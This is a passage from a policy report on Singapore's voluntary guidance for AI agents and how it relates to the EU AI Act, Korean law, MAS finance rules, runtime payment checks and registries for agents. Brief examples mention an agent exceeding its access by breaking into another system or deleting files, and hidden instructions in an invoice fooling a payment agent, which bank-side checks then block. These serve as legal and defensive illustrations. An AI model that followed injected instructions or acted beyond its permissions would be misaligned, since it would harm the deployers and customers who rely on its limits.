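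IMDA is also trying to influence technical standards by working directly with companies. According to AsiaOne, it is exploring with GoDaddy, Infoblox, Cloudflare and Google whether the internet's Domain Name System, which translates website names into the numerical addresses computers use, could also identify AI agents. If the system could confirm which company is behind an agent, a shop in Brazil could check a customer's agent without having heard of Singapore's framework. The project is at an early stage, and the companies would have as much influence over the result as IMDA.

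Singapore also took its case to the United Nations in September 2026, when its foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, called for common rules and testing standards for AI, and possibly a new international institution, as CNA reported in *Singapore proposes UN framework for global AI safeguards* (2026). The speech shows what Singapore wants, but not whether other governments have taken up its work.

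### The small states' playbook and the Singapore Consensus

Singapore announced an AI governance playbook for small states alongside its generative AI framework, as a list of official documents in Rahmat Lim & Partners' *Singapore launches Model AI Governance Framework for Generative AI* shows. Singapore and Rwanda released the playbook in September 2024 as a general guide to AI policy for governments with little money and few specialists. It came out more than a year before the Agentic Framework, so it cannot have introduced other small states to that framework's advice. A revised edition could, and would help ministries that have no staff to write their own guidance on agents.

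Small states can also find Singapore's older frameworks through international organisations. The OECD lists the 2024 framework in a catalogue of AI tools (*Model AI Governance Framework for Generative AI*), and the Commonwealth has a similar entry for the 2020 one (*Model AI Governance Framework*). These entries do not show that any government has used the frameworks.

The Singapore Consensus has a different purpose and audience. It lists research priorities for AI safety that came out of an April 2025 meeting in Singapore of more than 100 experts, including researchers from the United States and China. It divides the work into building trustworthy systems, assessing their risks, and monitoring and controlling them after release. Agents come up in these research problems, for example in work on how people can oversee systems that act on their own. But the document does not give deployers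 guidance on what to do with agents they already have.

The Singapore Consensus is evidence that Singapore can bring people together, which may be especially valuable when American and Chinese researchers have few other places to meet. It is weak evidence that Singapore's own ideas have spread, because Singapore supplied the venue and the name, but the priorities came from an international group of scientists.

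### Agent guidance from larger authorities

Several larger authorities have published work on agents, some of it too early to have copied the Agentic Framework. The UK's Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law, published a report on agents in early January 2026, about two weeks before the first version of Singapore's framework. NIST asked the public for information about agent security the same month, also before the framework came out. Both could have read the draft security guidance that Singapore's CSA released for consultation in October 2025, but the dates alone are not evidence that they did.

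France's data protection authority, the CNIL, had more opportunity to borrow from Singapore's framework, which came out six months before its own note on agents. The CNIL published the note with the country's AI and Digital Council on 20 July 2026. *Agentic AI*, a post on the law firm blog Inside Global Tech, describes the note as exploratory. The CNIL examines where agents strain the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and which legal and technical measures might help. It says the work is connected to discussions with other regulators, including the data protection authorities of the G7, a group of large, rich democracies that does not include Singapore.

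The blog mentions the CNIL's note alongside work by the British and Spanish data protection authorities and IMDA. This suggests that lawyers who advise global companies read Singapore's framework together with publications from much larger countries, but it does not show that the regulators read each other's work. If the French and Spanish authorities give similar advice, it is most likely because they enforce the same regulation.

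Common sources can also explain many similarities in security advice. Since the 1970s, computer scientists have recommended giving each program only the permissions it needs, so the US cybersecurity agency, CISA, could give the same advice about agents without getting it from Singapore. Even IMDA's term "action-space" comes from reinforcement learning, a branch of AI in which researchers had used it for decades. If the term appears in a foreign document, it might have come from there.

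Governments can also reach the same idea because they face the same problem. Lau told parliament that China, the United States and Estonia, like Singapore, are exploring ways to give agents trusted identities. Anyone who lets agents make payments will soon want to know who each agent is acting for, so the four governments could easily have come up with the idea separately.

Each of these overlaps is weaker evidence of borrowing than the copied phrases in the ASEAN guides. Hong Kong's privacy regulator could have borrowed from the Agentic Framework, which had been out for seven months, but it acknowledged a Chinese standard instead.

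Data protection authorities may be unlikely to borrow from the Agentic Framework, however good it is, because their job is to explain a law they enforce, while IMDA wrote general advice for deployers. A better test of the framework's influence will come when a government without such a law, or without a specialist AI regulator, has to write its first guidance on agents, though by then it may also have American, Chinese and European texts to choose from.

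## Does following voluntary guidance help a company comply with binding law abroad?

A company that follows Singapore's guidance on AI agents has done part of the work the EU AI Act requires, but the act gives it no legal credit for following the guidance. The company can reuse its logs, tests and approval procedures in Europe. It still has to show that they meet European rules, and some of those rules have no counterpart in Singapore's guidance.

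### Three meanings of interoperability

Officials often call AI frameworks "interoperable", which can mean three things. The weakest is *shared vocabulary*. Suppose Singapore and the United States both advise companies, in matching terms, to record when a person overrides an AI system. A company's staff can then see that one record might serve for both. The next is *reusable evidence*, where the record has enough detail for an assessor in either country. The strongest is *legal recognition*, where an authority accepts a foreign test or certificate as proof that a product meets domestic law.

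Governments usually arrange legal recognition through mutual recognition agreements, in which each side accepts certain tests or certificates from the other. Singapore has arrangements of this kind with Finland and Germany for cybersecurity labels on connected devices such as smart cameras. But the Finnish and German labels are voluntary, so these arrangements do not show that a foreign government would accept a Singaporean test as proof of compliance with a binding law.

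Singapore's claims about AI mostly concern shared vocabulary. In MDDI's *Singapore and the US to Deepen Cooperation In AI*, the two governments call their frameworks interoperable because they have completed a *crosswalk*, a table that matches the items of one framework to those of another. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Explaining the Crosswalk Between Singapore's AI Verify Testing Framework* describes the crosswalk as a guide to using one framework to meet the other's criteria. The crosswalk can help a company find evidence to reuse, but it cannot provide legal recognition. The American framework is itself voluntary, so satisfying it does not by itself make a company compliant with any American law.

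### What the crosswalks match

The first crosswalk, NIST (2023), matches AI Verify to NIST's AI Risk Management Framework. The matches are broad. For example, NIST's category on trained and accountable staff corresponds to parts of AI Verify on security, data governance, accountability and human oversight. A second crosswalk, NIST (2025), covers generative AI and matches individual actions. The table shows one such match in full.

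| | NIST's generative AI profile, action MS-4.2-004 | AI Verify, process 10.3.2 |
|---|---|---|
| What to do | Monitor and document cases where people or other systems override the AI's decisions. Check whether the overrides relate to problems with the origin of content. | Consider making the system flag decisions it is very unsure about, so that a person can review them. Monitor and evaluate cases where people or other systems override its decisions. |
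| Evidence to keep | Not specified | Internal documents on the flagging of uncertain decisions and on the overrides |

The right-hand column comes from *AI Verify Testing Framework* (IMDA and AI Verify Foundation, 2025). A company that records overrides for AI Verify has most of what NIST recommends, but it would still need to look into the origin of content. The two texts are similar partly because Singapore seems to have borrowed from NIST. Both refer to cases where "human operators or other systems override the GAI's decisions", and GAI is NIST's abbreviation for generative AI.

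Other matches are much looser. The 2025 crosswalk links 19 NIST actions to a single AI Verify check on getting feedback from people outside the development team. A company that has completed the check may have done only a few of those actions.

AI Verify Foundation's *Crosswalk* (2024) maps AI Verify to ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI. It covers the nine groups of controls in the standard's annex but not the main clauses, which an auditor also checks before granting a certificate. It is also out of date, because it matches three of the nine groups (policies, resources and the use of AI) only to a section of AI Verify called "organisational considerations", which the 2025 edition no longer has. Similar material on resources now appears under accountability, but companies have to make that match themselves.

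Nobody appears to have published a crosswalk for AI agents. NIST's *Crosswalk Documents* lists crosswalks to several international standards and to Japanese, Korean and Singaporean guidance, but none is specific to agents. IMDA's Agentic Framework does not include a crosswalk either. NIST also warns that listing a crosswalk does not mean NIST endorses the other framework, or that either framework fully covers the other.

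A company cannot use the older crosswalks as they are for an agent. AI Verify's logging check covers a model's inputs and outputs and whether a person accepted its recommendation, but it does not mention tool calls. A retailer could therefore complete the check with logs that do not show whether its refund agent looked up an order before paying.

### How the EU AI Act applies to agents

The AI Act has no separate category for agents. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) explains that a company's duties depend on its role and on the system's purpose, area of use and risk. The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* says that an agent will typically contain at least a *general-purpose* model, one that can do many kinds of task. In April 2026 Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, said that the act covers agents "mainly" through its rules on general-purpose AI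 (Bertuzzi, 2026, *AI agents covered by EU rules ‘mainly’ as general-purpose AI systems*). The Commission calls its views on agents preliminary.

Under the EU AI Act, several companies can have duties for the same agent. The developer of the underlying model must document it and have a copyright policy. The company that sells the agent under its own name is the provider, and the organisation that uses it is the deployer, as in Singapore's framework. Cooley's *Digital AI omnibus delays key deadlines introduces new rules* points out that the act applies to companies anywhere if they put AI systems on the EU market.

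Most of the provider's and deployer's duties under the EU AI Act depend on how people will use the agent. A retailer's refund agent is not normally high-risk, but *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) notes that such agents still have to meet transparency rules, so customers must know they are dealing with AI. AAIF's *The EU AI Act and the new rules for building AI agents* says this rule does not apply to an agent that only communicates with other machines. Singapore's advice on permissions and approvals goes well beyond what the Act requires for the refund agent, although European privacy and consumer law still apply.

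The European Commission's *AI Act* gives software that sorts job applicants' CVs as an example of a high-risk system. The provider of a high-risk system has to manage its risks throughout its life, use suitable data, document the system, and make it accurate and secure enough for its purpose. The provider also has to make sure that the system keeps logs automatically and that people can oversee it. The deployer has to follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor how it works, and keep its logs for at least six months.

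General-purpose agents are harder to classify because the same product can answer email in one office and screen job applicants in another. According to *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), the Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 treat a general-purpose system as high-risk unless its provider explicitly excludes high-risk uses in all relevant materials, including the instructions and terms of service. A deployer that starts using an office agent to screen applicants may become the provider under the act and take on a provider's duties. IMDA advises deployers to reassess risk when an agent's task changes, but it does not warn them that the change could alter their legal role in Europe.

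Companies don't have to meet the AI Act's high-risk requirements yet, because an amendment, the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before many of those requirements would have begun to apply. The table shows the position in early December 2026, based on the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, and the Commission's own account.

| Duty | Start date | Status |
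|---|---|---|
| Avoid eight banned practices, such as emotion recognition in workplaces | February 2025 | Applies |
| Support AI literacy among staff | February 2025 | Applies, with small changes |
| Document general-purpose models | August 2025 | Applies |
| Tell people when they are dealing with AI; label deepfakes | 2 August 2026 | Applies |
| Add machine-readable marks to AI-generated content | 2 August 2026, or 2 December 2026 for systems already on the market | Applies |
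| Do not offer AI that makes sexual images of people without their consent | 2 December 2026 | Applies |
| Meet the requirements for high-risk uses, such as recruitment and credit scoring | 2 December 2027 | Postponed from August 2026 |
| Meet the requirements for high-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 | Postponed from August 2027 |

The National Law Review warns companies not to treat the amendment as a general pause. On 2 August, European and national authorities began enforcing the rules already in effect, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

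### Why a Singaporean test report does not prove compliance

The AI Act states many requirements in general terms. For example, a high-risk system must be accurate to an "appropriate" level. European standards bodies are writing *harmonised standards* that turn such terms into specific procedures. Once the EU publishes a reference to a harmonised standard in its Official Journal, a system that conforms to the standard has a *presumption of conformity*. Authorities assume that it meets the legal requirements the standard covers, unless they find evidence that it does not.

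Whatever its quality, a standard creates a presumption of conformity only if the Commission requests it, recognised European bodies write it, and the Commission accepts the result. Neither AI Verify, the Agentic Starter Kit, nor a company's ISO/IEC 42001 certificate has gone through this process. Even the EU's own code of practice for general-purpose models does not create a presumption of conformity, according to the European Parliament's timeline. If harmonised standards are missing or inadequate, the Commission can adopt its own specifications with the same legal effect, but a foreign government cannot.

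So far, European companies can hardly use the presumption either. The Commission requested the standards for high-risk AI in May 2023, and the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The first standard, on quality management for AI providers, came out in October 2026. The others are still in preparation.

A Singaporean test report can still be useful as evidence. For recruitment systems, the act lets the provider assess its own product, so the provider could include a report from one of Singapore's accredited testers in its file, as long as the test covered the right version and the right risks. If an authority questioned the product, the report would help only as far as its contents were convincing.

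A mutual recognition agreement between Singapore and the EU would help companies that provide AI for recruitment very little. Under the EU AI Act, assessors from a country with such an agreement can work as official EU assessors, but recruitment AI doesn't need to be assessed by one. The agreement would be more valuable for AI in medical devices, which often need an independent assessment.

### A recruitment agent in Europe

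X0PA, a recruitment software company, is a good test of how far following Singapore's guidance helps a company comply with binding law abroad. IMDA reports that X0PA has gradually released its agents to existing customers. The agents score and rank applicants and explain their rankings, and some conduct interviews. Recruiters and hiring managers decide whom to shortlist and whom to select at the end, and they can override the agents' recommendations. X0PA trains them to recognise common failures, such as an agent misreading an unusual career path.

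If a company in Germany bought the system, X0PA would be the provider and the company would be the deployer. Human decisions at the two checkpoints would not stop the system from being high-risk. The act exempts some systems that only do narrow or preparatory tasks, but not systems that profile people, and scoring applicants for suitability is a form of profiling.

The table compares the main EU duties with Singapore's guidance, including AI Verify. "Met" means that a company following the guidance well would already be doing what the duty requires, although a regulator could disagree. The first three duties apply now, and the rest apply from December 2027.

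| EU duty | Who has it | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tell applicants when they are dealing with AI | X0PA | Met | IMDA recommends a clear notice in the interface at the point of interaction |
| Support AI literacy among staff | Both | Met | IMDA recommends training on what agents can do and how they fail |
| Avoid banned practices, such as reading applicants' emotions | Both | Untouched | Singapore's guidance has no list of banned uses |
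| Manage risks throughout the system's life | X0PA | Partly met | IMDA covers assessment, testing and monitoring, but does not require a documented review of risks to fundamental rights |
| Use suitable data and check it for bias | X0PA | Partly met | AI Verify covers data and fairness, but the Agentic Framework has little on training data |
| Prepare technical documents | X0PA | Partly met | Existing records would help, but the act prescribes the contents |
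| Log events automatically | X0PA | Met | IMDA recommends logging each step and preventing deletion |
| Make human oversight effective | X0PA | Met | IMDA covers approvals, overrides and automation bias |
| Reach a suitable level of accuracy and security | X0PA | Partly met | IMDA recommends tests but sets no level |
| Run a quality management system | X0PA | Partly met | IMDA covers responsibilities and changes, but not procedures for legal compliance |
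| Assess conformity, sign a declaration, add the CE mark and register the system | X0PA | Untouched | These are EU procedures |
| Report serious incidents to authorities | X0PA | Untouched | IMDA recommends ways to report failures, but not to European regulators |
| Keep logs for at least six months | Employer | Partly met | AI Verify recommends only a "reasonable duration" |
| Tell applicants about the AI's role and explain decisions | Employer | Met | AI Verify recommends telling affected people that AI was involved and which factors mattered |

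Singapore's guidance is most useful for building and running the system, and least useful where the EU AI Act bans a practice or requires a company to deal with an authority. The bans already apply, with fines of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover. According to X0PA's case study, interview agents may not fully capture an applicant's communication style. A developer that tried to fix this by inferring emotions from applicants' voices would risk breaking EU law, and Singapore's guidance contains no warning about this.

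Whether human oversight is adequate depends heavily on how the employer uses the system. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) argues that having a person approve or reject a proposed action, with a record of the decision, is exactly the oversight the act envisions. This is convincing for a single payment but less so for ranking applicants. Suppose 1,000 people apply and the recruiter reads only the 50 applications the agent ranks highest. The recruiter approves the shortlist, but no person has considered the other 950 applicants. They could easily include someone with an unusual career, whom X0PA admits its agents may misread. The employer could reduce this risk by having recruiters read a random sample of the lower-ranked applications.

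The amendment may make one of the partly met duties easier to meet. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the amendment gives companies a wider legal basis for processing personal data to detect bias. X0PA could process such data to check whether its agents rank applicants from an ethnic minority unfairly. IMDA's advice would help X0PA design the test, but European law would still determine which data it could use.

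It is also unclear how the logging duty applies to agents. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* says the EU's AI Office will have to clarify how the act's duties apply to the full sequence of steps an agent takes. A recruitment agent, for example, might search a database, score a CV and consult another agent before producing a ranking. If X0PA logs all these steps, as IMDA recommends, it will probably be ready for a strict interpretation, but it may have to redesign the system if it logs only the final scores.

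### South Korea's AI Basic Act

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Like the EU's act, it regulates AI mainly by use and has no separate category for agents. Recruitment is one of its "high-impact" uses. Companies that develop or offer AI for such uses must manage risks, provide human oversight, protect users, keep documents, and explain results as far as technology allows. They must also tell users in advance that a product uses high-impact or generative AI.

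X0PA would probably find the Korean law easier to comply with than the EU's. Singapore's guidance covers most of the practices the Korean law requires, but not some duties, such as the requirement for large foreign companies to appoint a local representative. The Korean law also does not require a declaration of conformity or a CE mark. The maximum fine is 30 million won, or roughly $20,000, and the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year.

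A crosswalk also connects Singapore's guidance to South Korea's indirectly. NIST (2024) matches its framework to a guidebook of 67 verification items from South Korea's Telecommunications Technology Association. A company could use NIST's framework to map AI Verify to the Korean guidebook, but it would lose some precision at each step. The guidebook is also voluntary and older than the act, so satisfying it does not mean a company complies with the act.

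### Lower costs, or another layer?

The AI Verify Foundation says that crosswalks are a step towards reducing "industry's cost to meet multiple requirements". This is reasonable, since writing one policy on human approval costs less than writing three, but no one appears to have measured the savings.

The available figures cover only the cost of EU compliance, and they are not very reliable. *EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027* (Mills, 2026) attributes to the Commission an estimate of €23,850 to €40,400 for certain high-risk systems. A Korean news report, *EU 고위험 AI 규제 2027년 12월로 미뤘지만…유럽 기업의 미국 추격엔 여전히 부담* (송, 2026), gives €29,300 per system per year. That is almost the same as the €29,277 in a 2021 study for the Commission, published three years before the act became law and before companies widely used AI agents. The real cost for an agent could be quite different.

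Critics can reply that voluntary guidance gives companies more documents to complete. AI Verify Foundation's *AI Verify Testing Framework* describes a checklist of about 100 items. A software tool can turn the answers into a summary report, but the company still has to gather the evidence and may have to reorganise it for a European file. Outdated crosswalks add to the work.

Both arguments can be right. Suppose, using invented figures, that preparing evidence under Singapore's guidance costs €20,000 and preparing an EU file from scratch costs €29,300. If the Singaporean evidence saves 40 per cent of the EU work, a company that does both spends about €37,600 instead of €49,300. But a company that only needs to satisfy EU law would spend about €8,300 more by doing both than by preparing the EU file alone. The savings go to companies that have other reasons to follow Singapore's guidance, such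 as customers in Singapore who expect it. A German company with no business there would do better to start with the AI Act.

The delay in Europe strengthens the case for using Singapore's guidance now. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act when does it become enforceable now* (2026) notes that postponing the high-risk requirements gives the standards bodies time to finish their work. But companies are already building agents, and it is usually cheaper to design logs and approval points into a system than to add them later. The final standards may differ from Singapore's advice in detail, but a complete log or a working approval point will probably still be useful.

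IMDA could make this preparation easier by publishing a crosswalk from the Agentic Framework to the AI Act's high-risk requirements. The crosswalk should also list the duties that Singapore's guidance does not cover, so that companies do not mistake a partial match for compliance. IMDA would have to revise it as the European standards come out, and should number and date each version so that companies can tell when one is out of date.

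## How does voluntary guidance become an obligation?

No authority in Singapore can fine a company simply for ignoring the Agentic Framework, but its advice can become compulsory for some deployers. A regulator may expect similar controls from the firms it supervises, a customer may write them into a contract, or a judge may use the framework to decide whether a company was careless. Legal scholars call this process *hardening*, and in Singapore it has gone furthest in finance.

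| Route | How it would bind a deployer | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Sector regulators | A regulator sets expectations for the firms it licenses | Observed in finance |
| Contracts | A customer requires its vendor to keep certain controls | Likely in finance, though the contracts are private |
| Government procurement | Agencies buy only agents that meet a standard | Possible |
| Insurance | An insurer refuses cover, or charges more, without certain controls | Possible |
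| Courts | A judge treats the guidance as evidence of reasonable care | Possible |

### The law that already applies

Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* points out that following the framework is voluntary, but organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do. Which law applies depends on the harm. If a retailer's refund agent leaks customers' addresses, the retailer may have broken its duty under the Personal Data Protection Act to make reasonable security arrangements. The penalty for a large company can reach 10 per cent of its annual turnover in Singapore. If the agent agrees to a refund, the Electronic Transactions Act stops the retailer from disowning the agreement merely because no employee reviewed it. A shopper whom the agent misleads about the return period may have a claim under the Consumer Protection (Fair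 Trading) Act. Other victims can sue for negligence, but must show that the retailer owed them a duty of care and that its carelessness caused their loss.

Criminal law is harder to apply to agents. Under the Computer Misuse Act, unauthorised access to a computer is an offence only if someone knowingly causes it. If an agent breaks into another company's system on its own initiative, its deployer may not have known.

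Singapore's best-known case on automated decisions, *Quoine v B2C2*, predates modern agents. In 2017 a fault on Quoine's cryptocurrency exchange let B2C2's trading program sell ether at about 250 times the market price. Quoine reversed the trades, and B2C2 sued. Quoine argued that the trades were a mistake and that B2C2 had taken advantage of it, so the court had to decide what B2C2 knew. The majority looked at what the programmer knew, because the program could only do what its code determined. In 2020 the Court of Appeal found that Quoine had broken its contract. A language model is much less predictable, and the person who wrote its instructions may never have imagined the deal it makes, so a court would have to decide whose knowledge counts.

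The Agentic Framework could matter most in a negligence claim. If an agent permanently deleted a client's files, the client could point to IMDA's advice that a person should approve irreversible actions, and the deployer could produce its approval records to show that it took care. But much of the advice lists things organisations "should consider" and sets no thresholds, so a judge may find it hard to say that a deployer fell short. The Highway Code has a firmer status because the Road Traffic Act expressly allows either side in a lawsuit to rely on a breach of it, though a breach is not in itself an offence. Parliament has given the Agentic Framework no such role, but a judge could still take it into account. The framework would carry more weight if most companies adopted the same controls, since courts often compare a defendant with others in its industry.

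The data protection regulator could turn voluntary guidance into an obligation sooner than the courts. The Personal Data Protection Commission has cited its own security guides when deciding whether an organisation's arrangements were reasonable. IMDA holds the commission's powers and also wrote the Agentic Framework, so it could use the framework in the same way after an agent leaks personal data. This would require no new law, but it would not cover an agent that pays the wrong supplier.

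### How finance turned principles into supervision

MAS began in 2018 with 14 broad principles on fairness, ethics, accountability and transparency, according to Linklaters. In November 2025 it proposed guidelines on managing AI risk, which it described as "supervisory expectations" for all financial institutions in an announcement reprinted in Mondo Visione's *Monetary Authority Of Singapore Guidelines For Artificial Intelligence (AI) Risk Management* (2025). Under the draft, each institution would be expected to keep an inventory of its AI and rate every use by its impact, its complexity and how heavily the institution relies on it. A consortium of 24 banks, insurers and other firms worked with MAS on a toolkit, published in March 2026, for putting the guidelines into practice.

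MAS issued the final guidelines on 7 October 2026. Xinhua's *Singapore issues AI risk-management guidelines for financial institutions* (2026) lists four main expectations. Institutions should make clear who is accountable for overseeing AI risks, manage those risks from development to retirement, manage the risks of AI supplied by others, and apply the guidelines in proportion to the risk. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology regulation, reports that the expectations on oversight and risk management systems take effect in October 2027, and those on AI life cycle controls and staff capability in October 2028.

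MAS can issue legally binding notices, but the guidelines are not law, and breaching them is not an offence and carries no civil penalty. A bank still has good reason to follow them, because MAS considers observance when it assesses an institution's risk, and it has strong powers over institutions it considers badly run. After repeated failures in DBS's digital banking services, for example, MAS made the bank hold about S$1.6 billion in extra capital. MAS was responding to outages, not to a breach of AI guidance, but the case shows why banks take its expectations seriously.

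Outsiders already describe the guidelines as if they were binding. Digital Policy Alert calls the expectations "requirements". Linklaters' *MAS Consults on New AI Risk Management Guidelines for Financial Institutions* described the draft as less prescriptive than the EU AI Act, but said it contained detailed controls that institutions "must adopt" and would probably require major compliance work. Both descriptions overstate the guidelines' legal force, but banks' compliance departments will probably treat the guidelines as binding.

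The guidelines cover agents along with every other form of AI, but they contain less about agents than that broad scope might imply. MAS intends to ask the industry in 2027 what further guidance on agents would be useful (Benicia Tan, 2026, *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore's financial sector*). A bank knows that its board must answer for an agent's risks, but it may have to wait for more specific advice on, say, when an agent may trade without approval. Former MAS chief Ravi Menon wants firm limits, and asks why an agent should have looser boundaries than an experienced portfolio manager (Tan Nai Lun, 2026, *Ex-MAS chief Ravi Menon*).

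MAS has turned guidelines into law before. In 2019 it made key elements of its guidelines on technology risk, such as applying security patches and protecting administrators' accounts, binding in a Notice on Cyber Hygiene. It chose only a few basic measures that every institution could carry out and an inspector could check. Some controls on agents would suit the same treatment, including a register of agents, a separate identity for each, and a working off switch. Advice on whether human reviewers are paying enough attention would be much harder to write as a rule.

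### Contracts, procurement and insurance

Financial institutions will be accountable even for AI that other companies develop or operate for them, according to CNA's *Financial institutions remain accountable for third-party AI under new MAS guidelines* (2026). A bank cannot meet that expectation if its vendor refuses to provide logs or explain how an agent works, so it has to ask for both in the contract. A vendor in California that has no dealings with MAS would then owe the bank a legal duty to keep the logs. Singapore's expectations can also spread abroad this way, because a vendor that builds better logs for one bank can sell the same product to others. Large banks are best placed to negotiate such terms.

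Government agencies are large customers too. They could buy agents only from vendors that follow the Agentic Framework, or ask vendors for a report from an accredited tester. Companies that never sell to the government would be unaffected, and small vendors might not be able to afford the test.

Insurers already ask companies applying for cyber insurance about measures such as multi-factor authentication. They could ask similar questions about an agent's permissions and approval points. To set a fair price, however, an insurer needs to know how much each control reduces losses, and there is little data on losses from agents. An insurer might well exclude agents from its policies instead, which would leave the deployer with the risk without requiring it to adopt any controls.

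### Checking a payment before it happens

MAS and eight companies, including HSBC, JPMorganChase, Mastercard and Visa, also published a more technical proposal, Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime (SAFR), as a white paper on 3 July 2026. It is for agents that make payments, submit trading orders, approve credit applications or take other actions on their own, according to Fintech News Singapore. Such agents can act too quickly for a person to step in, so SAFR puts the checks in the system that carries out the action. PYMNTS's *Your Bank's AI Agent May Need a Permission Slip* says a bank would confirm who the agent is, what it may do and how much risk it may take before any money or securities change hands.

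Suppose a company allows its agent to pay up to $10,000 at a time to suppliers on an approved list. The agent reads an emailed invoice and proposes to pay $8,000 to an account that is not on the list. Under a scheme like SAFR, the bank's system would check which agent is making the request, whether the company has authorised it to make payments, and whether this payment is within its limits. Because the account is not on the list, the system would block the payment or refer it to a person for review, and record what the agent proposed and why the payment was stopped. This would work even if hidden instructions in the invoice had fooled the agent, because the bank does not rely on the agent's judgement.

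Like Terminal 3's payroll limits, these checks would miss mistakes made within the limits, such as paying an approved supplier twice. If a company gives its agent a vague mandate, such as to invest spare cash sensibly, the bank has very little to check.

SAFR has even less formal weight than the guidelines. Baker McKenzie (2026) notes that it is neither regulatory guidance nor a supervisory expectation, and that it does not anticipate future directions. But MAS has continued to develop it. On 19 November, its managing director, Chia Der Jiun, announced a "know your agent" protocol as part of a new phase (Goh, 2026). The protocol would give a bank information on an agent's identity, the party it represents, its authority and mandate, its origin and its reliability. The bank could then decide what to let the agent do through a separate channel for agents.

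Until such a channel exists, Chia advises consumers not to give agents their login details. A bank that receives a correct password cannot tell whether the customer or an agent typed it, or whether the agent is following the customer's instructions. The customer also takes a legal risk. In its guidelines on electronic payments, MAS already tells customers not to disclose their access codes to third parties, and those who deliberately do so may have to bear the loss from an unauthorised payment.

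Chia asked who is responsible when an agent makes a mistake or exceeds its instructions, but did not answer the question. Better records would at least show which case applied. If the agent stayed within its mandate, the customer who set the mandate would be the obvious one to bear the loss. If the bank carried out a payment that the mandate forbade, the customer would have a strong argument against the bank. Responsibility is harder to assign when an agent stays within its limits but misunderstands its user, who may want to blame the vendor.

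MAS plans to test these arrangements in a sandbox with the Future of Finance Institute. In one trial, an agent could watch a company's cash and upcoming bills, decide when to move money, and move it using tokenised deposits (digital versions of bank deposits). The company would set the agent's mandate, and the bank would decide which instructions to accept. In the other trial, customers' agents would make payments using digital money.

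This protocol could become compulsory without any new law. If the main banks accept only agents that supply the required information, developers who want their agents to make payments in Singapore will have to supply it. Several of the companies behind SAFR operate worldwide and could use the same checks elsewhere. A small jurisdiction has unusual leverage in this case because global banks need its licence to do business there.

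### The October 2026 review

Outside finance, ministers have promised a review but have not yet proposed a rule. According to CNA, Josephine Teo told parliament on 6 October 2026 that the government was studying stronger safeguards for high-risk uses as AI systems become more autonomous. Her written answers called for a "risk-based and multi-layered approach". She also said no government agency had received a report of an unsupervised agent attacking its systems.

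Tan Kiat How gave more detail the next day, when MAS also issued its guidelines. *Existing guidelines apply to agentic AI risks; safeguards under review* (Elysia Tan, 2026) reports his statement that existing rules on incident reporting apply to agents. He added that sector regulators were working with the operators of critical information infrastructure, such as power and water systems, to assess which safeguards are necessary, "whether voluntary or not". This work is the clearest sign of where obligations outside finance might appear first. The Cybersecurity Act already requires these operators to follow codes of practice, so the government could add controls on agents to a code without passing a general AI law. Retailers and recruitment companies have no equivalent regulator for their agents.

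### Registries and identity schemes

In the November debate on a national registry, Jasmin Lau said trust in agents comes down to three questions: who the agent is, what it may do, and who is accountable for it. None of the schemes now under discussion fully answers all three.

| Scheme | Who is the agent? | What may it do? | Who is accountable? | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAS's "know your agent" protocol | Yes | Yes | Names the person or company represented, but does not settle liability | Planned |
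| Internet domain names | Yes, if it works | Not by itself | Points to the domain's owner | Exploratory |
| GovTech's internal registry | Yes | Not stated | Names the responsible officer | In development |
| Tin Pei Ling's national registry | Yes | Yes | Not stated | Proposed |

IMDA's work on domain names could build on a method that already protects email. A company publishes a cryptographic key under its domain name, and its mail server signs each message with a matching secret key. The recipient's server uses the published key to check the signature. An agent could sign its requests in the same way, so that an online shop could confirm that the agent came from a particular airline's domain. But anyone can register a domain cheaply, so a fraudster's agent could also have a valid signature.

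GovTech's more modest registry would help agencies keep track of the agents they deploy and the officers responsible for them, AsiaOne reports. The government can tell its own agencies to use it, so it may become an obligation sooner than the other three schemes. Before asking companies to register anything, officials would also gain experience with practical problems, such as how to record an agent that creates other agents.

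Both Tin and Lau want to avoid "walled gardens", in which an agent can prove its identity only on one company's platform. Visa and Google are among the companies already working on safeguards for agents in payments and online shopping. If each creates a separate system, a national registry would become more useful but also harder to introduce, because companies would already have paid for other systems. Voluntary registration could still become necessary in practice if banks and large shops turned away unregistered agents.

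### A trial stage or a way to postpone law?

Singapore's government presents voluntary guidance as a way to test ideas before legislating. Its record in financial regulation supports this. Over eight years, MAS moved from 14 short principles to detailed expectations, with industry trials and a public consultation in between, and its cyber hygiene rules show that it is willing to make guidance binding. SAFR also looks like a real trial, since lessons from its first phase led to the protocol in the next. A law on agents written in 2018 would have been useless, and even one written in 2024 would probably have included little on how a bank should verify an agent's mandate.

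The same history can support a less generous reading. When the last AI guidelines apply in October 2028, ten years after the principles, they will still be guidelines rather than binding rules. Outside finance, the ministry has not said what would trigger a binding rule. Meanwhile, a person harmed by an agent has to rely on general law that nobody has tested on agents, and pay for the lawsuit that tests it.

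A trial differs from a delay because it has a way to learn and a point at which somebody must decide. Finance has most of this. Supervisors can inspect banks and ask about failures, and institutions have deadlines, although MAS has not said when it would turn guidance on agents into a notice. The Agentic Framework has much less, since IMDA relies on volunteers for feedback and deployers do not have to report incidents to it. Teo has said that agencies have had no reports of attacks by agents, but that does not cover companies whose agents delete records or mishandle refunds.

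The view that voluntary guidance is a trial for binding rules is therefore convincing for finance, but the government has not yet justified it in other sectors. It could do that without rushing into a law. It could require deployers in a few high-risk fields to report serious failures, publish the totals each year, and set a date to decide whether the most basic controls should become compulsory. If it then decided against legislation, members of parliament would have evidence with which to judge that decision.

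## Can voluntary guidance keep pace with AI agents?

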